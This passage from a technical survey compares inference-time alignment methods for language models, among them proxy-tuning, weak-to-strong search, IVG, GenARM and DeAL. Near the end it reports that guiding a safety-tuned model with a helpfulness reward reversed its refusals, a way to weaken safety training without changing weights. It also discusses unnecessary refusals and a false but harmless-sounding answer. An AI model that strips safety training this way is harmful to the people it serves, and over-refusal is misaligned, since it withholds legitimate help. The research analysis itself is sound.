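In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but can't identify the right one. The large base model has learned the facts but may give the year instead. The ratio between the small tuned and untuned models' probabilities favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities favour the right city.

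Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula under the name proxy-tuning. They add the difference between the small models' logits, optionally multiplied by a strength λ, to the large model's logits. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that this form connects the formula to Controlled Decoding, with the small pair's advantage replacing a trained scorer.

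Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models from 2023 on 256 HH-RLHF prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They used GPT-4 to rate helpfulness and count factual errors. Applying the small pair's ratio to a large base model achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality that a large tuned model offers over a small one. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. Applying a large pair's ratio to a small base model improved helpfulness more than factuality. This fits the view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and most of its manner of answering from tuning.

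GPT-4 was an imperfect judge. Its judgments of whether a response contained any factual error matched those of crowdworkers only 61% of the time, although the researchers agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of the disagreements they examined.

Because ratios are additive, a user can also mix objectives. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on the helpful part of HH-RLHF and another on the harmless part, then varied the weights of the two ratios during decoding. Helpfulness and harm changed smoothly with the weights. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with a 70-billion-parameter one gave more helpfulness for a given rate of harmful responses.

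### Weak-to-strong search

Adding logits requires the large model's token probabilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, avoid this by using the small pair only to rank text that the large model has written. Their search works as follows:

1. It keeps W partial responses.
2. The large model samples K continuations of each, L tokens long.
3. The small pair scores all W × K texts by their log-ratio since the start of the response.
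4. The search keeps the W best and repeats until the responses are complete.

The search uses no penalty term for the large model, because that model generates every chunk and the search only chooses among a few samples. With W = 1, the search is the same as blockwise selection in Controlled Decoding, with the log-ratio as the score. If each chunk is also long enough to hold a full response, it becomes best-of-N.

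In one set of experiments, Zhou, Liu and colleagues used a reward model instead of human labellers to label preference pairs, then tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the pairs with DPO. They scored the final responses with the same reward model, so they could measure success by the exact reward behind the labels. On summarisation, the search did better than emulated fine-tuning and best-of-N with every large model they tried, up to Llama 3 8B, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning. On writing positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search if they chose its strength well. This may be because changing the tone takes only different words here and there, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

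The AlpacaEval 2.0 experiments used a ready-made pair, Zephyr-7B and its untuned version. Guidance raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small tuned model scored only about 10% on its own. A change in style can produce gains of about four points on this benchmark. Still, best-of-N and emulated fine-tuning mostly scored between the weak model and the strong one, so the advantage over other uses of the same ratio is more convincing than the absolute gain. Integrated Value Guidance later combined such ratios with a trained prefix scorer.

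### Does the ratio transfer?

The case for using a small pair's ratio on a large model rests on three premises:

- The small tuned model is close to optimal for the reward that people want.
- The models divide text into the same tokens.
- The values that the small pair has learned also hold for text that the large model writes.

If all three were true, the guided model would behave much like a large model tuned directly.

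The ratio can help even when tuning is imperfect, because a decoder only has to rank candidates, but tuning errors carry over into the ratio. The ratio is noisiest for improbable tokens, so Mitchell and colleagues tried filtering out those tokens and leaving their weights unchanged. A mild filter reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and two stricter filters raised them to about 0.35. Unreliable ratios on rare tokens therefore seem to matter less when the large model's own probabilities remain in the formula than when the ratio is used alone.

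Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning require the models to share a vocabulary, because the logits they add must refer to the same tokens. Weak-to-strong search avoids this requirement by converting each chunk to plain text and retokenizing it for the small models, so a GPT-2 pair can guide Llama 3. Limited access to the large model is another obstacle. With GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could see only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partial response, so they tested proxy-tuning on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Using a small pair updated with news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

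The weakest premise, even in theory, is that the small pair's values fit the large model's text. They may be wrong for the large model's completions, just as a prefix scorer's values may be when it was trained on another model's responses. In the two-token example, the small model's ratio favours B because half of the small model's endings after B are good. If only 5% of the large model's endings after B were good, emulated fine-tuning would still choose B 79% of the time, but direct tuning of the large model would choose it only 33% of the time. Guidance can still steer the large model toward the good ending after B, but this moves it further from its usual behaviour than the RLHF objective would justify.

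The small pair must also be able to evaluate the large model's text. The clearest evidence on this comes from Liu, Han and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 models. In the table, the small tuned model has 7 billion parameters and the others have 70 billion. They used a chat model to compute the ratio in every test except programming, where they used a model trained on code.

| Test | Large base model | Small tuned model alone | Proxy-tuned large model | Directly tuned large model |
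|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| GSM8K word problems | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Python functions (a correct one in ten tries) | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |

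Liu, Han and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the large base model and its directly tuned version on the first five tests. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the small chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap by the same method. The large base model starts so low mainly because it doesn't follow instructions, which any chat model can do.

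Proxy-tuning transfers style and refusal well, but mathematics and programming poorly. The proxy-tuned model was more truthful than the directly tuned one, perhaps because direct tuning can damage the base model's knowledge. On GSM8K, proxy-tuning closed about half the gap. On Python functions, it barely improved on the small model, and with a 13-billion-parameter base model it scored lower, at 65.7% compared with 68.9%.

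Tuning the small model specifically for mathematics raised the proxy-tuned score on GSM8K to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct tuning on the same data. In solutions to word problems, the ratio raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 to the left of an equals sign, where the model decides what to calculate, and by 0.06 to the right, where the answer is determined. A small pair can thus contribute a way of approaching problems, but not reasoning that the small model never learned.

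The ratio in these experiments also captures more than a value function learned from preferences. The Llama 2 chat models went through supervised training on instructions as well as RLHF, and the code model learned by predicting programs. The summarisation tests of weak-to-strong search are closer to the theory because the two small models differed only by DPO.

The strength of the guidance also matters here. When Liu, Han and colleagues increased λ from 0.2 to 2 on the misleading questions, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. Pushing the large model harder toward the chat model's behaviour made it decline to answer more often.

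### GenARM: a reward written as probabilities

*GenARM* (2024) sits between the explicit and the implicit approach. Its autoregressive reward model looks like a language model, but its purpose is to score text. As *PARM* (2025) describes it, the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that this network gives to the response's tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y<t)

where y<t is the text before token t. The network learns from preference pairs. Substituting its token scores into the RLHF solution gives the decoding rule

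π(z | x, y≤t) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · π_θ(z | x, y≤t)^(1/β)

GenARM's network, like FaRMA's, scores the whole vocabulary in one call. GenARM is explicit in the sense that it trains a network to be a reward, but it resembles an implicit value function because the reward takes the form of token probabilities.

A DPO model's probabilities combine ordinary language with preferences, so a DPO pair divides them by an untuned model's probabilities to remove the ordinary language. GenARM uses its reward network's log-probabilities directly as the reward, without this division, so the decoder needs one extra model instead of two.

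GenARM's prefix score is better described as a token-level reward that stands in for a value, because it generally differs from the soft value of GenARM's own reward for the model it guides. The log-probability of a prefix under π_θ equals the log of the sum of exp(r) over all completions, each with equal weight, whereas the soft value at β = 1 weights each completion by its probability under the base model. How well the score performs against DPO is an empirical question for the comparison with fine-tuned models.

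A user with several objectives can train one such network for each objective and take a weighted sum of their scores. *PARM* replaces the separate networks with a single one that adapts to the user's chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) continues this line of work.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

All these methods depend on the implicit reward being accurate on text that the tuned model did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained from the same starting model, with the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model computes the score with an extra layer on top of the network's internal representation of the response. The implicit model uses β times the log-ratio, as in DPO.

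They repeated this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. After training the models on UltraFeedback, they tested them on new UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They also trained on mathematics and tested in the other direction. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

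| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

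The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that if training raises the probability that a response begins with "Yes", other openings such as "Sure" must become less likely, so a response with the same meaning gets a lower implicit reward. The explicit score instead depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

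In a small experiment to isolate the effect, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model was right every time, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned to prefer particular words so strongly that it ranked paraphrased agreement below paraphrased disagreement. This is an extreme case because the models were trained on only eight responses, and the gap on UltraFeedback is much smaller.

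Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to recognise correct responses without being able to generate them. This counts against the suggestion that implicit rewards lag behind explicit ones because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They also tested the suggestion on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward, although the same model could not produce a single correct route.

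Dropping the untuned model from the ratio did not remove the gap either. GenARM's reward also consists of log-probabilities without a reference model, so it may be sensitive to wording too.

The experiments scored complete responses, so they measure the reward and not the value of a prefix. But a tokenwise decoder has to choose between wordings, since many of its candidates say the same thing in different ways. A large model guided by a small pair may also phrase its answers in ways that were rare in the small pair's training data, and the implicit reward did badly under that condition.

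After training on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. A year earlier, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had similarly observed that DPO models did well at judging reasoning tasks on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The implicit reward is therefore not always the worse guide for decoding, but the evidence favours training an explicit one when the subject is familiar and only the phrasing varies, as in most everyday conversation.

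## Implicit and explicit values tested side by side

Razin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on finished responses, but a decoder has to score unfinished ones. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of value during decoding, on single tokens and on chunks of text. Implicit values worked better on tokens and explicit values on chunks, so their method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), uses each where it worked better.

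### How IVG works

IVG builds on weak-to-strong search with two changes. First, while the base model writes a chunk, IVG adjusts the probability of every token using the probability ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version, as in emulated fine-tuning. Second, it ranks the chunks with a prefix scorer instead of this ratio.

Suppose a film review begins "The acting was", and the base model gives "dull" a probability of 0.4 and "superb" 0.2. If tuning halved the small model's probability of "dull" and doubled that of "superb", then guidance with λ = 1 changes the odds from 2:1 for "dull" to 2:1 for "superb". The scorer then compares whole chunks, some of which will contain "superb" but still become negative later on.

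Liu and colleagues could test each kind of value at each level by switching parts of this one algorithm on and off.

The small pair was trained with DPO, and the scorer with FUDGE's regression on the final reward. The paper uses V\* for both values, but they estimate different quantities. The ratio gives the soft value of the pair's implicit reward, while the regression gives the average reward of responses from the source that produced the training data. A difference in results may therefore come from what each value estimates as well as from whether it is implicit or explicit.

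### Sentiment and summaries

The first two tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to summarise Reddit posts. As in the tests of weak-to-strong search, a "gold" reward model for each task labelled the preference pairs and scored the final responses. The sentiment reward model agreed with held-out human labels 93% of the time, and the summary reward model did so 74% of the time.

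The implicit and explicit values both came from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They guided three larger GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. All these models share a vocabulary, which tokenwise guidance requires. The search kept four partial responses and extended each in four ways, adding five tokens at a time.

Liu and colleagues tried no value, the implicit value and the explicit value at both the token and chunk levels, for nine combinations. Ranking chunks by the explicit value raised the gold reward substantially on both tasks, and ranking them by the implicit value raised it less. On single tokens, the implicit value clearly helped with sentiment, while the explicit value had almost no effect. IVG achieved a higher gold reward than the other guidance methods. The comparison slightly favored IVG, because its reported result was the best from four guidance strengths, and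 chunk search and best-of-16 have no strength to tune.

### Chat models on AlpacaEval 2.0

The harder test used four chat models from 2023 as base models and two sets of guides. "Tulu guidance" takes the ratio between the chat model Tulu 2 7B after and before DPO, and adds a scorer built with an existing reward model and UltraFeedback. "Ultra guidance" derives both the implicit and the explicit values from Llama 2 7B and UltraFeedback, so it is the fairer comparison. The search worked in chunks of 30 tokens, keeping two partial responses and continuing each in two ways, so it always had four candidates. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, with Tulu guidance before the slash and Ultra guidance after it.

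| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-70b-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.04 | 16.93 | 19.51 | 25.58 |
| Implicit, tokens | 10.09 / 11.53 | 16.07 / 17.85 | 19.62 / 19.64 | 25.32 / 25.11 |
| Implicit, chunks | 11.96 / 12.36 | 18.57 / 18.20 | 22.77 / 22.78 | 28.62 / 28.76 |
| Implicit, tokens and chunks | 11.76 / 13.58 | 17.38 / 19.21 | 20.47 / 21.71 | 27.67 / 29.92 |
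| Explicit, best-of-4 | 12.00 / 12.51 | 18.70 / 18.58 | 22.10 / 24.04 | 28.71 / 29.29 |
| Explicit, chunks | 13.76 / 13.31 | 19.32 / 19.82 | 27.50 / 26.78 | 32.49 / 31.57 |
| IVG | 16.46 / 15.92 | 20.72 / 21.69 | 26.51 / 26.46 | 33.75 / 29.99 |

The clearest result is that the explicit value ranked chunks better than the implicit value did in all eight comparisons. Its average gain over the base model was 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the implicit value. The explicit value also did better on chunks than on finished responses, where best-of-4 with the same scorer gained only 2.7 points.

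Implicit guidance of single tokens changed the win rate by an average of 0.1 points. Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate fell from 16.93% to 16.07% with Tulu guidance and rose to 17.85% with Ultra guidance. Both changes are within the sampling error, which is roughly one point for a win rate near 17% on 805 prompts. Two separate reward models scored the guided responses higher than the unguided ones in all eight cases, including the one where the win rate fell by 0.86 points. The guidance therefore changed the text, but the changes hardly raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4.

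This looks much weaker than the earlier successes of emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, probably because those methods mostly guided untuned models, which had not learned to follow instructions. The four chat models already followed instructions, so the ratio could add less.

### When the combination helps

IVG beat explicit chunk ranking alone in five of the eight cases. On the two Llama models, the implicit guidance added 1.4 to 2.7 points. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the score by 1.0 point with Tulu guidance and 0.3 with Ultra guidance. On Mixtral, it raised the score by 1.3 points with one type of guidance and lowered it by 1.6 with the other. The abstract presents Mistral-7B's rise from 19.51% to 26.51% as a success for IVG, but explicit chunk ranking alone reached 27.50%.

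Where combining the two values helped, the gain was larger than the sum of their separate gains. With Tulu guidance, the implicit value added 0.05 points to Llama-2-7b-chat on its own and 2.70 points on top of explicit chunk ranking. Tokenwise guidance probably makes some chunks better and others worse, and ranking with a good scorer filters out the worse ones. This works only if the scorer doesn't share the guide's errors. When the Tulu ratio both guided the tokens and ranked the chunks, all four models did worse than with chunk ranking alone. But with Ultra guidance, three of the four did better, so shared errors are at most part of the explanation.

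IVG runs two extra language models for every token. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the simpler approach of using that computation on more than four candidates would have improved results as much.

Explicit tokenwise guidance did so badly that Liu and colleagues reported only its scores from the two reward models, not win rates. On one of these reward models, Starling-RM-34B, all the methods in the table scored between −5.83 and −5.05. Explicit tokenwise guidance barely changed the Llama models' scores, but with Tulu guidance it lowered Mistral-7B's score from −5.72 to −11.12 and Mixtral's from −5.67 to −8.85. One possible cause is that Liu and colleagues chose the guidance strength on Llama-2-7b-chat and used it for every model.

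### What might explain the pattern

Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on single words, such as "like" in place of "dislike", whereas a summary depends on wider context. This can explain why tokenwise guidance helps more with sentiment than with summaries, but not why implicit and explicit values differ. If single words decide the tone, guiding each token with an explicit value should have helped too, but it barely did. Ranking chunks with an explicit value also worked well on sentiment.

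A better explanation is what each network learns to distinguish. The small pair assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the ratio compares "like" and "dislike" directly. A prefix scorer has to detect the small difference between two texts that differ only in the last word, and FUDGE's training barely penalizes it for getting that difference wrong. Suppose that final rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and that one token typically changes the expected reward by 0.05. Ignoring the last token would add only 0.0025 to the scorer's squared error, or 0.25% of the variance in the rewards. Ignoring the last 30 tokens would add about 30 times as much, so training penalizes the scorer more for failing to distinguish one chunk from another.

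*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* also attributes the problem to training. Earlier methods independently fit the value at each token to the final reward. The paper instead uses a loss that only requires a response's values to match the reward in aggregate. This improved both the value estimates and the guided responses, so an explicit value can work on single tokens if it is trained in a way that suits them.

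A theorem from Razin and colleagues also favors explicit rewards. It assumes one-token responses and a network whose internal representations stay fixed. After training, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, while an explicit reward can rank them correctly if the representations group similar tokens together. The theorem alone would predict the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, but its condition that the tokens are unseen seldom applies to everyday words such as "like", which appear many times in the training data. In addition, the theorem's explicit model learns from comparisons, whereas FUDGE fits a shared final reward.

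### Why the ratio is weaker on chunks

To rank a chunk, the decoder adds up the log-ratios of all its tokens, so one unusual token can dominate the sum. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 adds 2.3, more than three times as much as a token that rises from 0.3 to 0.6. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes this problem with "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce, and multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. This changes the two contributions above to about 0.0001 and 0.31. Tokenwise guidance is less affected because the base model's probability keeps junk tokens rare.

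The implicit value function has another weakness: it is sensitive to wording, so two chunks with the same meaning may get quite different scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's implicit reward generalises poorly before Razin and colleagues identified this sensitivity.

The summed log-ratio also depends on length. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked it over 32 solutions that a tuned model wrote to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. In every solution, it rose as tokens were added, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores, although wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones. This is expected for the tuned model's own text, where the average log-ratio is the KL divergence and each token adds to it. Best-of-N has this problem, but chunk search mostly avoids it because its candidates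 are equally long until one of them ends.

Better training can reduce these weaknesses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains the ratio itself on the values of prefixes and tests it on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the mistake in a mathematical solution. The new model consistently beat a DPO reward and an earlier implicit reward for reasoning steps. The earlier implicit reward averaged 23.8 when the score covered the whole solution so far and 25.4 when it covered only the current step, which fits with errors building up in longer sums.

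### Checks from other decoders

An explicit score does not automatically rank chunks well. In *TreeBoN*, which builds responses as a branching tree of chunks, an ordinary reward model did only very slightly better than best-of-N, and a weighted version of DPO's implicit reward did better still. The paper's explanation is that reward models do not learn to score partial responses. Liu and colleagues trained their scorers on partial responses, so the advantage they found applies to explicit values trained that way.

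Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, compared several decoders on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. GenARM, which guides tokens with a reward written as log-probabilities, scored 70.5% (counting ties as half a win) against ARGS, which guides them with an ordinary reward model. It scored 58.4% against Cascade Reward Sampling, which applies an ordinary reward model to longer segments. These results are consistent with the idea that log-probability rewards suit tokens and ordinary reward models need longer pieces of text, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

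Shen and colleagues also measured how strongly each method favored the next token of a good response over a plausible alternative. For both DPO and GenARM, the preference was weak at the start and grew as the text got longer. Such guidance may therefore influence the opening words least, and those words often determine whether a model complies with a harmful request.

### Merge and Guide

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Merge and Guide* that explicit values could guide single tokens well. To let users set the balance between two objectives, they first average the weights of several tuned models to get a base model that suits the chosen balance, then guide it token by token. All the language models and value models in the comparison have 7 billion parameters and come from Llama 2.

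The explicit value model has a separate output for each token in the vocabulary, so it rates every next token in one call. It learns by regression on the final reward, as in FUDGE. Each model took about 22 GPU-hours to train. The implicit value is the log-ratio between the probabilities given by a model tuned with PPO and those given by the supervised model it started from.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues measured success by hypervolume. For each balance between the two objectives, they plotted the average rewards as a point. The hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles between these points and a fixed reference point, so a larger hypervolume means better trade-offs. In the table, "separate" means one value model per objective, and "merged" means a single model made by averaging the separate models' weights.

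| Objectives | No guidance | Implicit, separate | Explicit, separate | Implicit, merged | Explicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 9.457 | 9.647 | 10.952 | 9.654 | 10.088 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.873 | 7.118 | 7.175 | 7.168 | 7.036 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 2.563 | 2.636 | 2.582 | 2.724 | 2.501 |

With separate models, the explicit value did much better than the implicit value on humour, less than 1% better on harmlessness, and 2% worse on summaries. With merged models, it did better only on humour. Most of the evidence for explicit values therefore comes from the one pair of objectives that includes humour.

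Xie, Zhang and colleagues attribute that result to unstable preference tuning. When they tuned the humour model with PPO, it repeatedly moved too far from its starting point, so they had to stop early. The ratio inherited this half-trained model's defects. The regression for humour was stable and quickly reached about 80% accuracy.

Their training records suggest that the reverse can also happen. The explicit model for faithfulness learned slowly and its accuracy fluctuated, and the explicit value did worse on summaries. Each kind of value thus did worst where its own training had gone badly. Three pairs of objectives are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation fits all three better than a general advantage for either kind.

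### Do the two papers conflict?

They disagree only about whether an explicit value can guide single tokens. Liu and colleagues found that it did nothing or caused harm, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues used it to raise hypervolume by 16% on humour. Several differences could account for this:

- Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave each token its own output, so their network could learn differences between tokens more directly than a scorer that rates one prefix at a time.
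- They chose the guidance strength separately for each task, on validation data.
- They measured success with the reward models that had trained the guides, whereas AlpacaEval uses an outside judge.
- Their implicit values came from PPO instead of DPO, and the PPO run for humour failed.

*Merge and Guide* doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' results on chunks, because it never ranked chunks by explicit values. For summaries, it added a search over chunks to its merged implicit guidance, which raised the hypervolume from 2.676 to 2.933. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that implicit values help on chunks too.

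The evidence therefore supports the advantage of explicit values on chunks well, at least for scorers trained on prefixes. The advantage of implicit values on tokens is weaker, since it was clear on sentiment but almost absent on AlpacaEval, and it may depend on how the explicit value function was trained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain their results and that training methods other than DPO and FUDGE might produce different ones.

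For someone choosing between the two, the main differences are these:

| | Implicit value | Explicit value |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A preference-tuned model and its untuned version; for tokenwise use, the same vocabulary as the base model | A reward model or labelled responses, and a training run for the scorer |
| Outputs | The change in value from each possible next token, but no absolute level | The value of a prefix, which the decoder can also compare across prompts |
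| Assumes | The tuned model is close to optimal for the intended reward, and its preferences suit the base model's text | The base model would finish a prefix much as the writers of the training responses did |
| Best evidence | Adjusting single words, as in sentiment | Ranking chunks of about 5 to 30 tokens |
| Fails when | Tuning was unstable, good answers use unfamiliar wording, rare tokens dominate the sum, or candidates differ in length | Prefixes differ by one token, the scorer never trained on partial text, the reward is hard to predict, or the subject is unfamiliar |

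## DeAL's tests on harmlessness and helpfulness, and setting the balance

A simple program could score DeAL's lookaheads for keywords and word limits, but scoring them for harmlessness and helpfulness requires a learned reward model, and people have to judge the results. The two goals conflict, so guiding a model toward both means deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

### Three reward models and three sets of prompts

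Huang and colleagues built three reward models by fine-tuning copies of OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on HH-RLHF. One was trained on the harmless comparisons, one on the helpful comparisons, and one on both (the joint reward). The base model, MPT-7B-instruct, is more than fifty times the size of each reward model.

Human annotators judged the harmlessness of responses to HarmfulQ and to test prompts from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and the helpfulness of responses to test prompts from the helpful part. Each score in the table is the fraction of responses they judged harmless or helpful, respectively. The reward models were not trained on HarmfulQ, so it tests them on unfamiliar questions. The safety prompt, from the developers of Llama 2, instructed the model to avoid dangerous or legally questionable advice.

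| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, reranked by harmless reward | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Beam search, reranked by helpful reward | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmless reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpful reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

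With the joint reward, DeAL beat the safety prompt on all three sets. Reranking with the harmless reward hardly changed harmlessness, but using the same reward model during DeAL's search raised the HarmfulQ score to 1.00. Under a simple adversarial prompt, 73% of DeAL's responses were harmless, compared with 20% for safety prompting.

### How many responses stand behind each score

In the preprint, Huang and colleagues don't report how many responses the annotators labelled, but the scores suggest about 30 for each cell of the table. Of the 45 separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, 43 match multiples of 1/30 rounded to two decimal places. For example, 0.43 is 13/30 and 0.77 is 23/30. The other two, 0.34 and 0.48, fit 10/29 and 14/29, as if one label were missing. If each score came from 60 responses, about half of the scores should be odd multiples of 1/60, such as 0.42 or 0.55,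 but at most one is. The sample size of 30 is an inference, and the calculations below depend on it.

On HarmfulQ, 30 responses are harmless with the joint reward, compared with 19 with the safety prompt. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. On the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the counts are 20 and 13, a gap that would occur by chance about 7% of the time. On the helpful part, they are 20 and 18, which is no evidence of a difference. There is some uncertainty even in the perfect score on HarmfulQ, because if 9.5% of the guided model's responses were harmful, a sample of 30 would still contain no harmful ones 5% of the time.

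### Safety or refusal?

With the harmless reward alone, DeAL scored 1.00 on HarmfulQ but only 0.23 on helpfulness. The base model scored 0.33 on helpfulness, so guidance may have made the model less helpful, although the difference is only three responses. The difference from the joint reward's helpfulness score of 0.67 is much clearer. DeAL scored 1.00 on HarmfulQ with either reward, but HarmfulQ has no harmless questions, so it can't measure how useful a model is to ordinary users.

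Some refusals in the paper's examples add little safety. In one, a user asks how to express anti-immigration views illegally. With the helpful reward alone, the model suggested lawful options, such as writing to a newspaper or attending a rally. With equal weights on the two rewards, it answered only "You could start a blog." With at least 75% of the weight on harmlessness, it refused. The first answer had already steered the user toward lawful behaviour, so the refusal mainly removed useful information, although Huang and colleagues describe the progression as gradually removing information about how to cause harm.

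Even with the joint reward, DeAL could still give a false answer that sounded harmless. When asked whether some people enjoy an unusual sexual practice, the base model correctly said yes, but DeAL with the joint reward answered "I don't think so." On a question about oily skin, DeAL with the joint reward kept the base model's specific advice, whereas reranking with the helpful reward returned "Good luck!"

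However, the harmless reward didn't make the model refuse everything. On the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the annotators accepted only 57% of its responses, and a model that always refused would presumably have done much better. Many of these prompts are conversations that have already gone wrong, and Huang and colleagues say the prompts mix harmlessness and helpfulness in complicated ways. The perfect HarmfulQ score therefore shows that DeAL can stop a model from complying with openly malicious questions. Measuring how many of the model's refusals are unnecessary would require harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as someone choosing a lock asking how burglars usually get into houses.

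### DeAL and RLHF with the same reward model

Huang and colleagues compared guidance with fine-tuning by using the joint reward both to tune Dolly-v2-3B with RLHF and to guide the untuned version with DeAL. They chose this smaller model because of limited computing power and left out the harmless part of HH-RLHF because its prompts mix harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
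|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeAL, harmless reward | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| DeAL, helpful reward | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| RLHF, joint reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| RLHF and DeAL together, joint reward | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Huang and colleagues write that DeAL did slightly better than RLHF on HarmfulQ. The difference is one response out of 30, since DeAL's score of 0.83 is 25 harmless responses and RLHF's 0.80 is 24.

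RLHF's lead on helpfulness is larger, at 21 responses against 16, but it is also uncertain. The gap is 17 percentage points with a standard error of 12, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points in DeAL's favour to 41 points in RLHF's, so the data fit both a substantial advantage for RLHF and no difference. This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both methods answered the same prompts, a paired comparison could be more precise. But even if RLHF's response was the only helpful one on five prompts and DeAL's was on none, a split that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance 6% of the time.

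Combining DeAL with RLHF scored highest on HarmfulQ, with 28 harmless responses compared with 24 for RLHF alone, but the four-response gap could be due to chance. On helpfulness the combination only matched RLHF, although Huang and colleagues write that it outperformed every other method on both sets. There is still good reason to expect the combination to help, because DeAL can only choose among the tokens to which its base model assigns the highest probabilities, and RLHF should put better tokens among them.

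In one example, a user asked how to find people who share their racist beliefs. The RLHF model's response named online forums, DeAL's urged the user to learn about the damage racism does, and the two combined produced a refusal. The refusal was as safe as DeAL's response but had less content.

Guidance can also work against safety training. When Huang and colleagues applied the helpful reward to the RLHF model, DeAL reversed the model's refusals in all four examples they tried. Anyone with full access to a model's token probabilities can therefore weaken the effect of its safety training without changing the weights.

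### Weighting two rewards

A user who wants a balance between harmlessness and helpfulness can add the two separate rewards:

h = w · r_harmless + (1 − w) · r_helpful

Changing the weight w requires no retraining. Huang and colleagues tried five settings on MPT-7B-instruct.

| Weight on harmless reward | Weight on helpful reward | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
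| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
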